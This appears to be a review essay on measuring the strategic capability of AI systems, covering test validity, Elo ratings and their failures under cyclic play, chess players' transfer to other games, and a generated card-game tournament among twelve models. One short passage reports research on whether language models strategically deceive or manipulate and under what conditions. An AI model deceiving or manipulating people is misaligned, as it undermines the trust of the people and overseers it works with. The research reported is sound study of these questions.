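# Measuring the real-world strategic capability of general AI systems

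## What strategic capability means and what a valid test of it requires

Strategic capability is the ability to reach goals when the outcome depends on other agents who choose and respond. Diplomats, poker players and wage negotiators all need it. An engineer calculating the load on a beam needs it much less, because the beam does not respond to the engineer's plan. For decades, AI researchers built strategic programs for one game or one family of games, such as AlphaZero for chess and similar board games, Libratus and Pluribus for poker, and Cicero for the board game Diplomacy. Researchers have since turned to general AI systems, chiefly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can attempt almost any task a person can describe. Because these models are not built for a particular game, a result in one game matters mainly as evidence of broader strategic capability.

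Researchers have looked for evidence of strategic capability in game tournaments, long strategy games, negotiations, wargames and forecasting questions. Whether the scores support claims about how a system behaves outside the test depends on what strategic capability is and what makes a test of an unobservable ability valid. Psychologists have debated the second question since the 1950s.

Recent definitions of strategic capability differ in scope. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, describes strategic competence as the ability to anticipate how others will respond, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when first moves fail. It distinguishes this from skill at technical problems, while acknowledging that the two may overlap. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats foresight as the distinguishing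 feature, meaning that a player anticipates what its counterparts will do and weighs the effect on its own decision. *SOM* (2026), which presents a method for modelling opponents, also defines strategic reasoning as a procedure, in which a player studies the opponent's history, infers its strategy and then adjusts its own. A definition by procedure is narrower than one by results, because a player can sometimes do well against others without thinking about them.

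### Six parts of the ability

Six parts lend themselves to observation. For each, something other than the ability can produce the same record.

| Part | What an observer can record | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling others | Forecasts of another player's next move, checked against the move | Copying the frequencies of past moves |
| Bargaining | The terms of a deal, compared with the worst terms each side would accept | A counterpart who concedes to everyone |
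| Forming and keeping alliances | Who supports whom, for how long, and what each gains | Rules under which support costs nothing |
| Planning over many steps | Early sacrifices that pay off later | A standard opening learned by heart |
| Deceiving and detecting deception | False statements that change what another player does; accuracy in telling false from true | Honest errors that happen to mislead; distrust of everyone |
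| Adapting to an opponent | A change of play after the opponent changes, and its effect on results | Random play, which no change of opponent disturbs |

Most tests of these parts are games in the economist's sense, with fixed players, permitted moves and payoffs. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, as in two-player poker. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as when two firms both want a contract but disagree about the price. A game has imperfect information when players cannot see everything that bears on their choice, such as the other's cards. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, which makes it a useful benchmark. In a mixed-motive game, an equilibrium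 strategy generally carries no such guarantee. There may be several equilibria, and how well a player does then depends on which one the others expect.

That guarantee also makes a score an unreliable measure of opponent modelling. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) studied a two-action game of hide-and-seek played over 50 rounds. The seeker gains a point when the two players' actions match and loses one when they differ, and the hider's payoffs are reversed. The opponents were programs with known rules for updating their beliefs, so the researchers could look up what an opponent believed at any moment and how likely it was to choose each action. One program, ToM2, models an opponent that is itself learning.

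Xie and his co-authors fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on records of past play labelled with the right action. Before training, it lost an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker against ToM2; afterwards, it gained 2.3. As hider, its average loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. These improvements may not mean that the model learned to read its opponent. When the researchers asked a version fine-tuned in a related format to report the opponent's belief about it, the mean squared error was 0.0161, worse than the 0.0105 from always guessing one half, though this test covered only six recorded matches. The improved payoffs are also close to zero, which is the average result of flipping a fair coin every round, whatever the opponent does, so the training may have mainly taught the model to be less predictable.

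The larger GPT-5.4 showed a related gap. When told the opponent's true belief, it chose the best available action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7% without that information. In a separate test, where it had to infer the belief from the history of play, it again did worse than the constant guess. At least here, using information about an opponent and obtaining it are separate skills. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction by testing models under two conditions. The model either reads a description of how many steps ahead its opponent reasons or must infer that number from a sample of the opponent's past actions.

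Adapting to an opponent is another separate skill. Xie and colleagues also report on a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good play. Against a program that repeats whatever has just won and switches after a loss, the model earned +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider. Against GPT-5.4, it earned −8.6 as seeker and −17.5 as hider. Its high scores against a predictable program did not carry over to a more flexible opponent. There is no matching score from before the training, so we can't tell how much the training helped or hurt.

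### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A propensity is what a system tends to do, rather than how well it can do it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system with excellent communication skills and little tendency to manipulate. Such a system may well fail at persuasion tasks. An examiner who saw only the failures could mistake them for a lack of skill, and would then be unprepared if a different instruction or further training made the system more willing to manipulate.

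Capability and propensity call for different mathematical models. In the standard model of test-taking, the chance of success on an item always rises with ability. It is given by P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A propensity, however, can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, P = A·σ(a(θ − b₁))·σ(a(b₂ − θ)), so that success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂; the factor A scales the peak to 1. For example, someone who must choose between a sure 10 dollars, an even chance of 30 and a 1% chance of 500 does best with the middle option, worth 15 on average. Too much caution favours the sure 10 dollars, and too much appetite for risk favours the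 1% chance. Estimates of propensity from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone. However, the tasks were deliberately easy and the researchers used instructions to push the models towards each tendency, so the results may not hold for tendencies that appear unprompted in a hard negotiation.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A test therefore gives only a lower bound on the capability if the system doesn't try, and often nobody knows how hard it tried.

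Capability and propensity are easiest to confuse in the case of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) treats documented examples as settling that models can deceive strategically, but treats the conditions under which they will as an open question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed seven assessments of studies on strategic deception and rated four weakly plausible, two speculative and one weakly implausible. Its main criticism is that most of the studies told the model to pursue a deceptive goal or steered it strongly towards one. Such studies can show that a model is skilled at deceiving, but they provide little evidence about whether it would deceive without that instruction or steering.

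### A test of negotiating skill

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a language model negotiates. She writes 100 scenarios in which the model sells a used car to a buyer who follows a script. Each side has a reservation value, the worst price it would accept. If the seller would take as little as $6,000 and the buyer would pay up to $10,000, a price of $9,000 gives the seller three quarters of the $4,000 at stake. The model's score is its average share across the scenarios, counting a failed deal as zero, and it scores 0.70.

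This number describes 100 conversations with a script, while "the model is a good negotiator" is a claim about a construct, the psychologists' term for a quality nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that quality. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the idea for qualities that no single outcome or fixed set of tasks fully defines. Negotiating skill is one such quality, and so is strategic capability as a whole.

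The tester would first want to know whether the score is *reliable*, meaning that the same model gets about the same result on a second run. If a rerun gives 0.45, there is little point in interpreting the 0.70. Reliability is not enough, however, because a model that always demands 9,000 may score very consistently against this buyer without negotiating at all. Cronbach and Meehl also observe that how much a score should change depends on the theory of the trait, and a bargaining score that stayed the same when a stubborn buyer replaced a timid one would be suspicious.

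A negotiation test has *content validity* to the extent that its scenarios cover the kinds of negotiation it is meant to measure. The tester has to specify those kinds and draw scenarios from them systematically. A test made up of a hundred car sales would leave out contracts with several issues to trade against each other, talks with a long-term partner, and deals in which a third party can make a better offer.

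*Convergent validity* requires that the score correlate with other measures of the same skill, such as a salary negotiation that someone else designed. *Discriminant validity* requires that it not correlate with measures of unrelated skills, such as arithmetic. Cronbach and Meehl show how to use both kinds of correlation to estimate upper and lower bounds on how much of a test's variation reflects the intended skill. Their example is creativity, but the same calculation applies to negotiation. If the negotiation score correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, and we assume arithmetic is no part of negotiating skill, then 0.40² = 16% of the score's reliable variation reflects something other than negotiating. If the score correlates 0.60 with an imperfect but relevant measure of real bargaining, then roughly 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that does reflect the skill. The true share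 would then lie between 36% and 84%.

*Predictive validity* is how well a test score forecasts a later outcome, called the criterion, such as how much money the model earns selling real cars. *Ecological validity* is how closely the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. A test can have either without the other. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who uses a block test because it predicts something he cares about, though he does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks. A lifelike simulated car lot, on the other hand, may fail to predict earnings from real sales if its simulated buyers all share one weakness.

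The criteria used to validate a test also have faults. Money earned in a car market, for example, partly reflects luck and the quality of the cars. Cronbach and Meehl describe how a measure can at first be validated against a poor criterion and later prove better than it, as the thermometer did with the human sense of warmth. Early intelligence tests were accepted because they agreed with teachers' judgments, but psychologists later trusted the tests more than the teachers. The same could happen with strategic tests, but only after a body of other evidence had accumulated to support them.

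Training can also undermine a test's validity. Cronbach and Meehl adopt the rule that a test remains valid if coaching improves both test scores and school performance, but is a poor measure if coaching improves only the scores. Training a model on thousands of used-car scenarios is a form of coaching. Testing the model on other kinds of negotiation would show whether it has become a better negotiator or only learned to score higher on used-car scenarios.

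Two further sources of error are specific to AI systems. One is the harness, the software that describes the situation to a model, gives it tools and turns its text into moves. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), a study of generated card games, uses a simple harness. The model receives the rulebook, then at each turn what it could have observed so far and a menu of legal actions, and must answer in a fixed data format. A parser repairs small formatting errors, and if that fails, the software plays a random legal move. In the worst case this happened on 0.33% of moves, too few to matter much. Under a stricter harness, a capable negotiator could lose deals because it wrote "$9,000" where the program required "9000", and the score would partly measure formatting.

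The other problem is contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. A model may have read the used-car scenarios, a discussion of them, or a textbook chapter with the same numbers. The risk is especially high for well-known games, because so much has been written about them online. Using new games ensures that a model hasn't memorised the solution. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that the model can still apply general strategic knowledge to new games, and should be able to, because that knowledge is part of what the test is meant to measure.

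### Three accounts of what validity demands

Measurement theorists disagree about what this evidence has to establish. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three positions, each of which would require something different from the tester in the used-car example.

In the *nomological account*, which goes back to Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of lawlike relations to other constructs and to observations. The tester would write this network down before she wrote any scenarios. Negotiating skill, for example, might consist of estimating the other side's limit, timing concessions and trading across issues. It should rise with skill at modelling others and have little to do with spelling. She would then build a test for each component, give all the tests to many models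 and compare the correlations with the ones she had predicted. If they didn't match, she would not know whether the test or the theory was wrong. Freiesleben would suspect the test first, because AI benchmarking is still young.

On the *inferential account*, which Samuel Messick set out in 1989 and Kane refined in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. The tester would spell out each step: from 100 transcripts to the score of 0.70, from that score to other car sales, from car sales to negotiation in general, and from there to a decision to let the model buy parts for a factory. Every step needs its own support, and the last needs the most. Freiesleben objects that this tells the tester how to defend a conclusion about negotiating skill but gives her little help in saying what negotiating skill is.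 Cizek also objects, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, that support for what a score means and support for how people use it are different concerns, and that calling both "validity" has held the field back.

The *causal account* is the strictest. According to Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity*, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A tester would therefore need to find the model's negotiating skill inside the model and show that changing it changes the price of the car. Freiesleben doubts that this is feasible at present. Researchers have traced fairly narrow behaviours of language models, such as addition or recalling facts about a place, to internal mechanisms, but nothing as broad as reasoning. The experiment that gave GPT-5.4 its opponent's true belief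 is a weaker kind of intervention, because it changes the model's information, and Xie and colleagues say explicitly that their measures do not identify the model's internal algorithm.

Freiesleben favours the nomological account as a middle way between the other two. Borsboom objects to this sort of view that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben concedes that coherent correlations do not prove a cause, but holds that a real cause would produce them, so a test without them is doubtful on either view. Schimmack raises a practical objection in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complaining that few psychologists ever followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown. AI researchers have one advantage, since they can give the same model hundreds of tests at little cost. But the established networks describe human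 minds, and nobody knows whether the abilities that go together in people also go together in language models. For strategic capability, the six parts listed above are at best the beginning of a network. Researchers can test whether they rise and fall together with statistical methods such as factor analysis, which looks for a few common sources behind many scores.

### How existing benchmarks fare

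A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks support the claims that people make from them. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened them down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers selected 445 of these and answered a standard list of questions about each. A second reviewer independently answered the same questions for 46 of the papers. Agreement between reviewers, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the percentages they report are approximate.

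Of the papers, 78% defined what they set out to measure, but about half of those definitions were contested. About 61% described a composite of several abilities, as any definition of strategic capability must. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Around 40% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams (the paper gives both 42.6% and 38.2%), which raises the risk of contamination. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the others often cannot tell whether one model's lead is real or due to chance.

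The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and it does not report separately on tests of strategy, which may be better or worse than average. Still, only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The reviewers judged 119 benchmarks realistic in themselves. Of the remaining papers, 23 compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, which for the used-car test would mean real sales, and 308 did not.

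## How game ratings are computed and what they can predict

A game rating turns a record of wins and losses into one number per player. The best known is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess and which researchers now also use for Go programs, StarCraft players and language models. If players i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the expected score of player i is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400)),

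where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should take about 76% of the points. A lead of 400 points gives 91%.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant such as 16 or 32. With K = 32, a player rated 200 points above their opponent gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

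The Elo formula is a version of the older Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength w and sets the chance that i beats j at wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). Substituting w = 10^(r/400), where r is the player's rating, gives the Elo formula, so a player with a 200-point lead is about 3.2 times as strong. In practice, the two differ mainly in how people fit them. A Bradley–Terry fit finds the strengths that make all the results together most probable, so the order of the games doesn't matter. Elo updates ratings after each game, which suits human players because their skill changes over time.

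*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) points out that *Elo* refers to both a model of how games turn out and a procedure for estimating the ratings. More games will improve a poor estimate but won't correct a wrong model.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that if every pair of players meets equally often, the ratings settle where each player's predicted total score equals its actual total score. Two players with the same total therefore get the same rating, whoever they scored their points against, which makes it easy to see when the model is wrong.

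### What one number loses

Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each player scores one point from its two matches. Equal ratings predict that same total, at half a point per match, so all three players get the same rating. The formula then gives each player a 50% chance of winning every match, even though the results are certain.

Elo assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Cyclic dominance, in which C beats A instead, breaks this assumption. Ten players, for example, form 45 pairs, but their ratings contain only nine independent differences. The other 36 dimensions of the results are cyclic, and no ratings can represent them.

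If an exact copy of C joins the pool and the two copies draw with each other, B gains an opponent it always beats and A gains one it always loses to. The fitted ratings move to about +92 for B and −92 for A, with both copies of C at zero. The formula now gives B a 74% chance of beating A, although B has never beaten A and no player's skill has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues give a similar example and warn that anyone can inflate a player's rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats. Copies distort the ratings only when the Elo model doesn't fit the results exactly, but a pool of AI systems may well contain several versions of the same model.

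Real programs also form cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to eight Go programs, seven of them variants of AlphaGo, and looked closely at three: an AlphaGo variant that used a value network, which estimates who is winning; another that used a policy network, which proposes moves; and Zen.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo prediction | Prediction with a cyclic term |
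|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from a repair described below.

Ratings can also put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, trace this to a second assumption, that skill differences add up. If A beats B 60% of the time, A leads B by about 70 points. If B also beats C 60% of the time, Elo implies that A leads C by about 140 points and beats C 69% of the time, but A's actual win rate against C can be different.

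Suppose player 1 beats both of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best of the three by any ordinary standard. But if each pair plays once, player 2 has the higher expected total, 1.40 points against 1.10, because it beats player 3 so often. Elo therefore rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and predicts that it will win 61% of their matches, when it actually wins 45%. A tournament with many weak entrants would likewise favour players that are good at beating weak opponents reliably, and these may not be the best players against a strong opponent.

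### Repairs and their costs

Balduzzi and colleagues split the results into a transitive part, which ratings can represent, and a cyclic part, which they cannot. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. A rating difference is a log-odds on another scale. Their multidimensional Elo keeps the rating and gives each player two more numbers, x and y. The log-odds that i beats j are then

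rᵢ − rⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

The added term changes sign when the players swap places, as it must, and it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at the same time. In the Go example, adding it was enough to predict the favourite correctly in all three pairings. More complicated cycles need more pairs of numbers, which makes the model more likely to fit noise. Bertrand and colleagues found that on two sets of randomly generated results, models with more parameters were worse at predicting unseen matches.

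Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging* to deal with copies. The method uses a hypothetical game in which two managers each pick a player from the pool to send into a match, and may pick at random with any probabilities they like. An equilibrium of this game is a mix of players that no other mix beats on average. If there are several equilibria, the method takes the most even one. Each player's rating is its average log-odds against that mix. In rock-paper-scissors, the mix is one third of each player. If a copy of C joins, C and its copy get one sixth each, A and B keep their thirds, and everyone's rating remains zero.

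That ranking is correct for three players who beat each other in a circle, but it predicts none of their matches. The ratings can also change abruptly. In one of the paper's examples, which combines a cycle with an ordinary ranking, there is a point where an arbitrarily small change in the results lowers one player's rating by the equivalent of about 260 Elo points. Balduzzi and colleagues list other drawbacks: the method depends on which players are in the pool, doesn't let users choose the weights, and judges everyone against the hardest opposition.

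The method also works on tables of agents and tasks. For 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, it put the human player in a tie for first place, although several programs beat the human on a plain average. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the benchmark had too many games that suited the programs of the time. So the choice of tasks can distort a ranking, just as the choice of opponents can.

To address the problem of additivity, Bertrand and colleagues give each player a strength u and a consistency v. For a transitive game, the log-odds that i beats j are vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ). The stronger player is always the favourite, and for a given gap in strength, the result is more predictable between two consistent players than between two erratic ones. This model ranks the three players in the example above correctly. However, readers have to interpret a second number for each player, and if the game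 is mainly cyclic, the numbers no longer give a ranking.

Other researchers rank agents using methods from the theory of elections. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) treats each task as a voter whose ballot ranks the agents, and combines the ballots with a voting rule. One rule, Ranked Pairs, compares agents two at a time. It accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In an ordinary election, adding a clone of an agent cannot change which agent ranks first. However, the rule produces only a ranking, so it cannot predict how often one agent will beat another, and a narrow win on a task counts as much as a large one.

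The guarantee about clones also assumes that all the ballots have been collected. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested several methods, including Elo and Ranked Pairs, in a simulation where the evaluator collects results gradually. Adding eight near-copies to a pool of eight agents generally increased errors in ranking the original eight, particularly for the top three places. Some of the increase may be due to having twice as many agents to sample.

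### Where cycles are common

How much these faults matter depends on how often strategies form cycles in the games people actually play. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that most such games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is how many strategies at that level beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrow again near perfect play.

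"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have a very large number of strategies of middling skill that beat one another in cycles. In the proof, each strategy uses its early moves to signal an identifying number, reads the opponent's number, and then deliberately wins or loses according to a fixed table. Any pattern of wins and losses is possible if the players can signal enough information before either result is ruled out. Tic-tac-toe allows every pattern among 47 strategies, and Go contains a cycle at least 2^1000 strategies long. No sensible person would play this way, so the proof gives little indication of how often players meet cycles in practice.

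Czarnecki and colleagues sampled strategies in nine real games. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players each by varying the search depth and random choices of standard search programs, including some that tried to lose. The StarCraft players came from a learning system. For each game, they then found the equilibrium mix, set aside the players in it as the first cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. The clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the weakest and strongest play. The researchers acknowledge that their sampling may not cover all strategies evenly.

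*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in human games from two online chess sites, using both this clustering method and a count of rock-paper-scissors cycles. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), where cycles were most common among players who won between 40% and 60% of their games.

Bertrand and colleagues also analyzed more than 4.7 million chess games and 1.7 million StarCraft games between humans. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, their method recovered a fully transitive game. StarCraft looked less transitive, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. However, the chess games all came from highly rated players, and the spinning top hypothesis predicts few cycles at that level.

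A rating therefore summarizes play better among chess experts than among players of intermediate skill. A language model that plays a game moderately well may be in that intermediate range, where its results depend heavily on which opponents it faces, although none of these studies tested language models.

Some games have no narrow top. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, Czarnecki and colleagues found that the clusters kept growing as play improved. A good Blotto player has to mix many plans, because an opponent who foresees a single plan can beat it. They regard Blotto as a game for theorists rather than for play. But predictability is also a weakness in many real conflicts, and it isn't obvious that those would look more like chess than like Blotto.

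### What a rating predicts outside its pool

Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating therefore has no meaning outside its pool. A chess rating can't be meaningfully compared with one from CivBench, a benchmark based on a long strategy game, and two chess ratings from separate pools are comparable only if some players appear in both. Adding rated humans to a pool of programs makes the programs' ratings comparable with human ratings, but only for that game.

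The rules of a game also specify who is playing, which moves are legal and what counts as winning. In a trade dispute, the parties may have to discover who has influence, think of an option nobody has proposed, or decide whether a partial success is worth having. A record of games doesn't show how well a player can do these things, because the rules settle them in advance.

A specialised chess engine only plays chess, so its rating is no evidence about other tasks. A general model's chess rating could be, because the same model also writes emails and plans budgets. A high rating could reflect skill at looking ahead or keeping track of a complicated position, which would help with other tasks. It could also reflect the thousands of chess games in the model's training data, or a harness that suits its style of answering. One way to distinguish these explanations is to check whether the models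 that lead in one game also lead in others. GENSTRAT offers some evidence that rankings carry over to new card games.

### Chess players in other games

People are general systems too, and many have Elo ratings. Economists have tested whether strong chess players also reason well in games they haven't practised. The tests used games that call for *backward induction*, which means working back from the end of a game to find the best first move.

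In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue while the total amount of money grows. If the first player stops on the first turn, they get $4 and the second player gets $1. If the first player continues and the second stops, they get $2 and $8. If both continue through all six turns, they get $256 and $64. But the second player would get $128 by stopping on the last turn, so a selfish player stops there. The first player, expecting this, should stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn. In equilibrium, the first player stops on the first turn, and both players get far less than if they had continued to the end.

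*Field centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) found that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped immediately when they played the centipede game. According to *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (causal-methods, 2020), a teaching page that works through the data, all 26 grandmasters stopped immediately, compared with 76% of international masters, the next title down, and 7.5% of students in a laboratory. On this evidence, a chess rating predicts play in another game well.

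*Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) repeated the experiment as closely as possible at two American tournaments, with very different results. Only 3.9% of 102 first movers stopped at once, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did. Playing other games in the same session doesn't explain the gap, since only 1.9% stopped immediately when the centipede game came first. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for instance by agreeing in advance to draw or to split prize money. That might explain their result, but not why the players in the earlier experiment behaved so differently.

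First movers who passed at the first turn earned $44.85 on average, against the $4 they would have had by stopping, so continuing was not a mistake either. The centipede game is a mixed-motive game, and the best choice depends on what the other player will do. The earlier laboratory results also suggest this. The working-paper version of *Field Centipedes* reports that students reached the equilibrium outcome ten times as often when they faced chess players. A player's choice reflects expectations and willingness to cooperate as well as skill at backward induction, so it partly measures propensity.

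Levitt and colleagues therefore added a game in which players have no reason to cooperate. In Race to 100, two players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. If they may add 1 to 9, a player who brings the total to 10 can then reach 20, 30 and so on up to 100, whatever the opponent adds. If they may add 1 to 10, the same reasoning gives winning totals of 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89 and 100.

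The chess players did much better in the version with round numbers. In 57.3% of pairs, one player reached the first winning total and made no mistakes from there, compared with 12.6% in the other version. Grandmasters were the most likely to solve the round-number version at their first chance (50%, compared with 39% of all players), but the differences between chess ranks were generally small. Skill in these games had no systematic relation to stopping in the centipede game. Of the fifteen players who made no errors in either race, ten had the chance to stop the centipede game at the first turn, and none did.

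Levitt and colleagues connect the drop from 57.3% to 12.6% with the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess players struggle to apply their skills in unfamiliar settings, even closely related ones. They did not test non-players in the races for comparison, but they cite Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler, who found that 14% of players solved a related, shorter game on their first move. That is close to the chess players' figure in the harder version, although the comparison is rough because the games differ in length.

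Some skill transferred between the races. Players who had already played the round-number version reached a solution by the second winning total in nearly 30% of the harder games, about twice the rate of those who hadn't. Although the two games differ only in whether a player may add 10, about 70% of the pairs with that practice still had no solution by then.

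## Tests with newly generated games and solved games

Chess players did much worse in a version of Race to 100 without the round numbers, so a good test of strategic skill needs games that its players haven't practised. GENSTRAT, the study of generated card games mentioned earlier, uses software that can produce a new game and its rulebook whenever a tester wants one. For some of these games, the researchers could also compute perfect play, a standard that doesn't depend on which other players are in the pool.

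### How GENSTRAT makes a game

The software assembles two-player, zero-sum card games with betting and imperfect information, a family that includes simplified versions of poker. It uses a whole number, called a seed, to choose a deck, hand sizes, a sequence of phases (such as betting rounds, auctions and peeks at hidden cards) and the conditions that determine which phase comes next. Each component has its own rule text, and the software joins these texts into a rulebook.

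Many random combinations make poor games, so Shadarevian and colleagues simulated 2,000 deals of random play for each candidate game. They rejected a game if players made more than ten moves each on average, if one seat won more than 65% of the decided deals, or if too many of its rules almost never mattered. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. They then picked 50 games that were as different as possible on a set of preliminary complexity measures.

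Game 4643 has eight cards, a 10, jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Each player starts with 10 chips, puts 3 into the pot and receives three cards. Players with certain hands may secretly look at one of the opponent's cards. In the first betting round, players may bet as much as they have. Before the second, each may pay for another look, at a 50% risk of losing a chip, and then both draw a card. After the betting, if either player has a pair, there is a round of secret choices that move chips or cards, and if the first player has a king, both players may swap a random card. The highest total wins, but each king loses 3 points and a pair of jacks gains 3. A king is therefore worth no more than a 10, and two jacks (25 points) beat two queens (24).

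The researchers describe each game on five axes, which they measure with simple programs rather than language models.

| Axis | What the researchers compute |
|---|---|
| State space | How many distinct situations players reach in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions changes with later play and unseen cards |
| Opponent dependence | How much the comparison between actions changes with the opponent |
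| Information | How much a search program loses if it ignores its own cards when it plans |
| Precision | The cost of a small departure from the best action, such as a slightly larger bet |

Temporal contingency mattered most. To calculate it, the researchers simulated every legal action under many combinations of later play, opponents and hidden cards. Results vary partly because some actions are better on average, and partly because some circumstances are lucky whatever the player does. The rest of the variation is interaction, meaning that which action is better depends on the circumstances. Temporal contingency is the interaction's share of the total variation.

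However, a game can get a high score without requiring any planning. In an example from Shadarevian and colleagues, a player makes a single move, guessing the result of a hidden coin flip. There is nothing to plan, but the game gets the maximum score of 1 because the better guess depends entirely on the coin.

### The tournament

Twelve models played the 50 games, nine in April and May 2026 and three in September. A match is a single deal. The models play each deal twice with the seats swapped, so that each gets any lucky hand once. They aren't told who their opponent is and have no memory of earlier deals. The full tournament has 20,206 complete pairs of deals, or 40,412 matches.

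The researchers fit the equation y = αᵢ − αⱼ + ε, where y is model i's chip gain minus model j's, αᵢ and αⱼ are the models' strengths, and ε is chance. The strengths sum to zero across the twelve models. This is effectively the Bradley–Terry model with chip margins in place of wins. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a fitted strength of 0.72, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, has one of −2.56. The predicted margin between them is therefore 0.72 − (−2.56) = 3.28 chips in Astra's favor, and the actual average was 3.20.

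| Model | Strength on all 50 games (95% interval) | Strength on the eight hardest (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 (0.52 to 0.94) | +1.52 (0.95 to 2.09) |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | +1.22 (0.88 to 1.57) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 (0.42 to 0.84) | +0.74 (−0.23 to 1.55) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) | +1.28 (0.96 to 1.59) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 (0.34 to 0.56) | +0.72 (0.28 to 1.20) |
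| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 (0.24 to 0.64) | +1.10 (0.58 to 1.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 (0.08 to 0.25) | +0.11 (−0.23 to 0.45) |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | −0.26 (−0.61 to 0.07) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) | −0.10 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 (−0.56 to −0.39) | −1.07 (−1.41 to −0.74) |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.47) | −1.22 (−1.62 to −0.83) |
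| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 (−2.67 to −2.45) | −4.05 (−4.46 to −3.61) |

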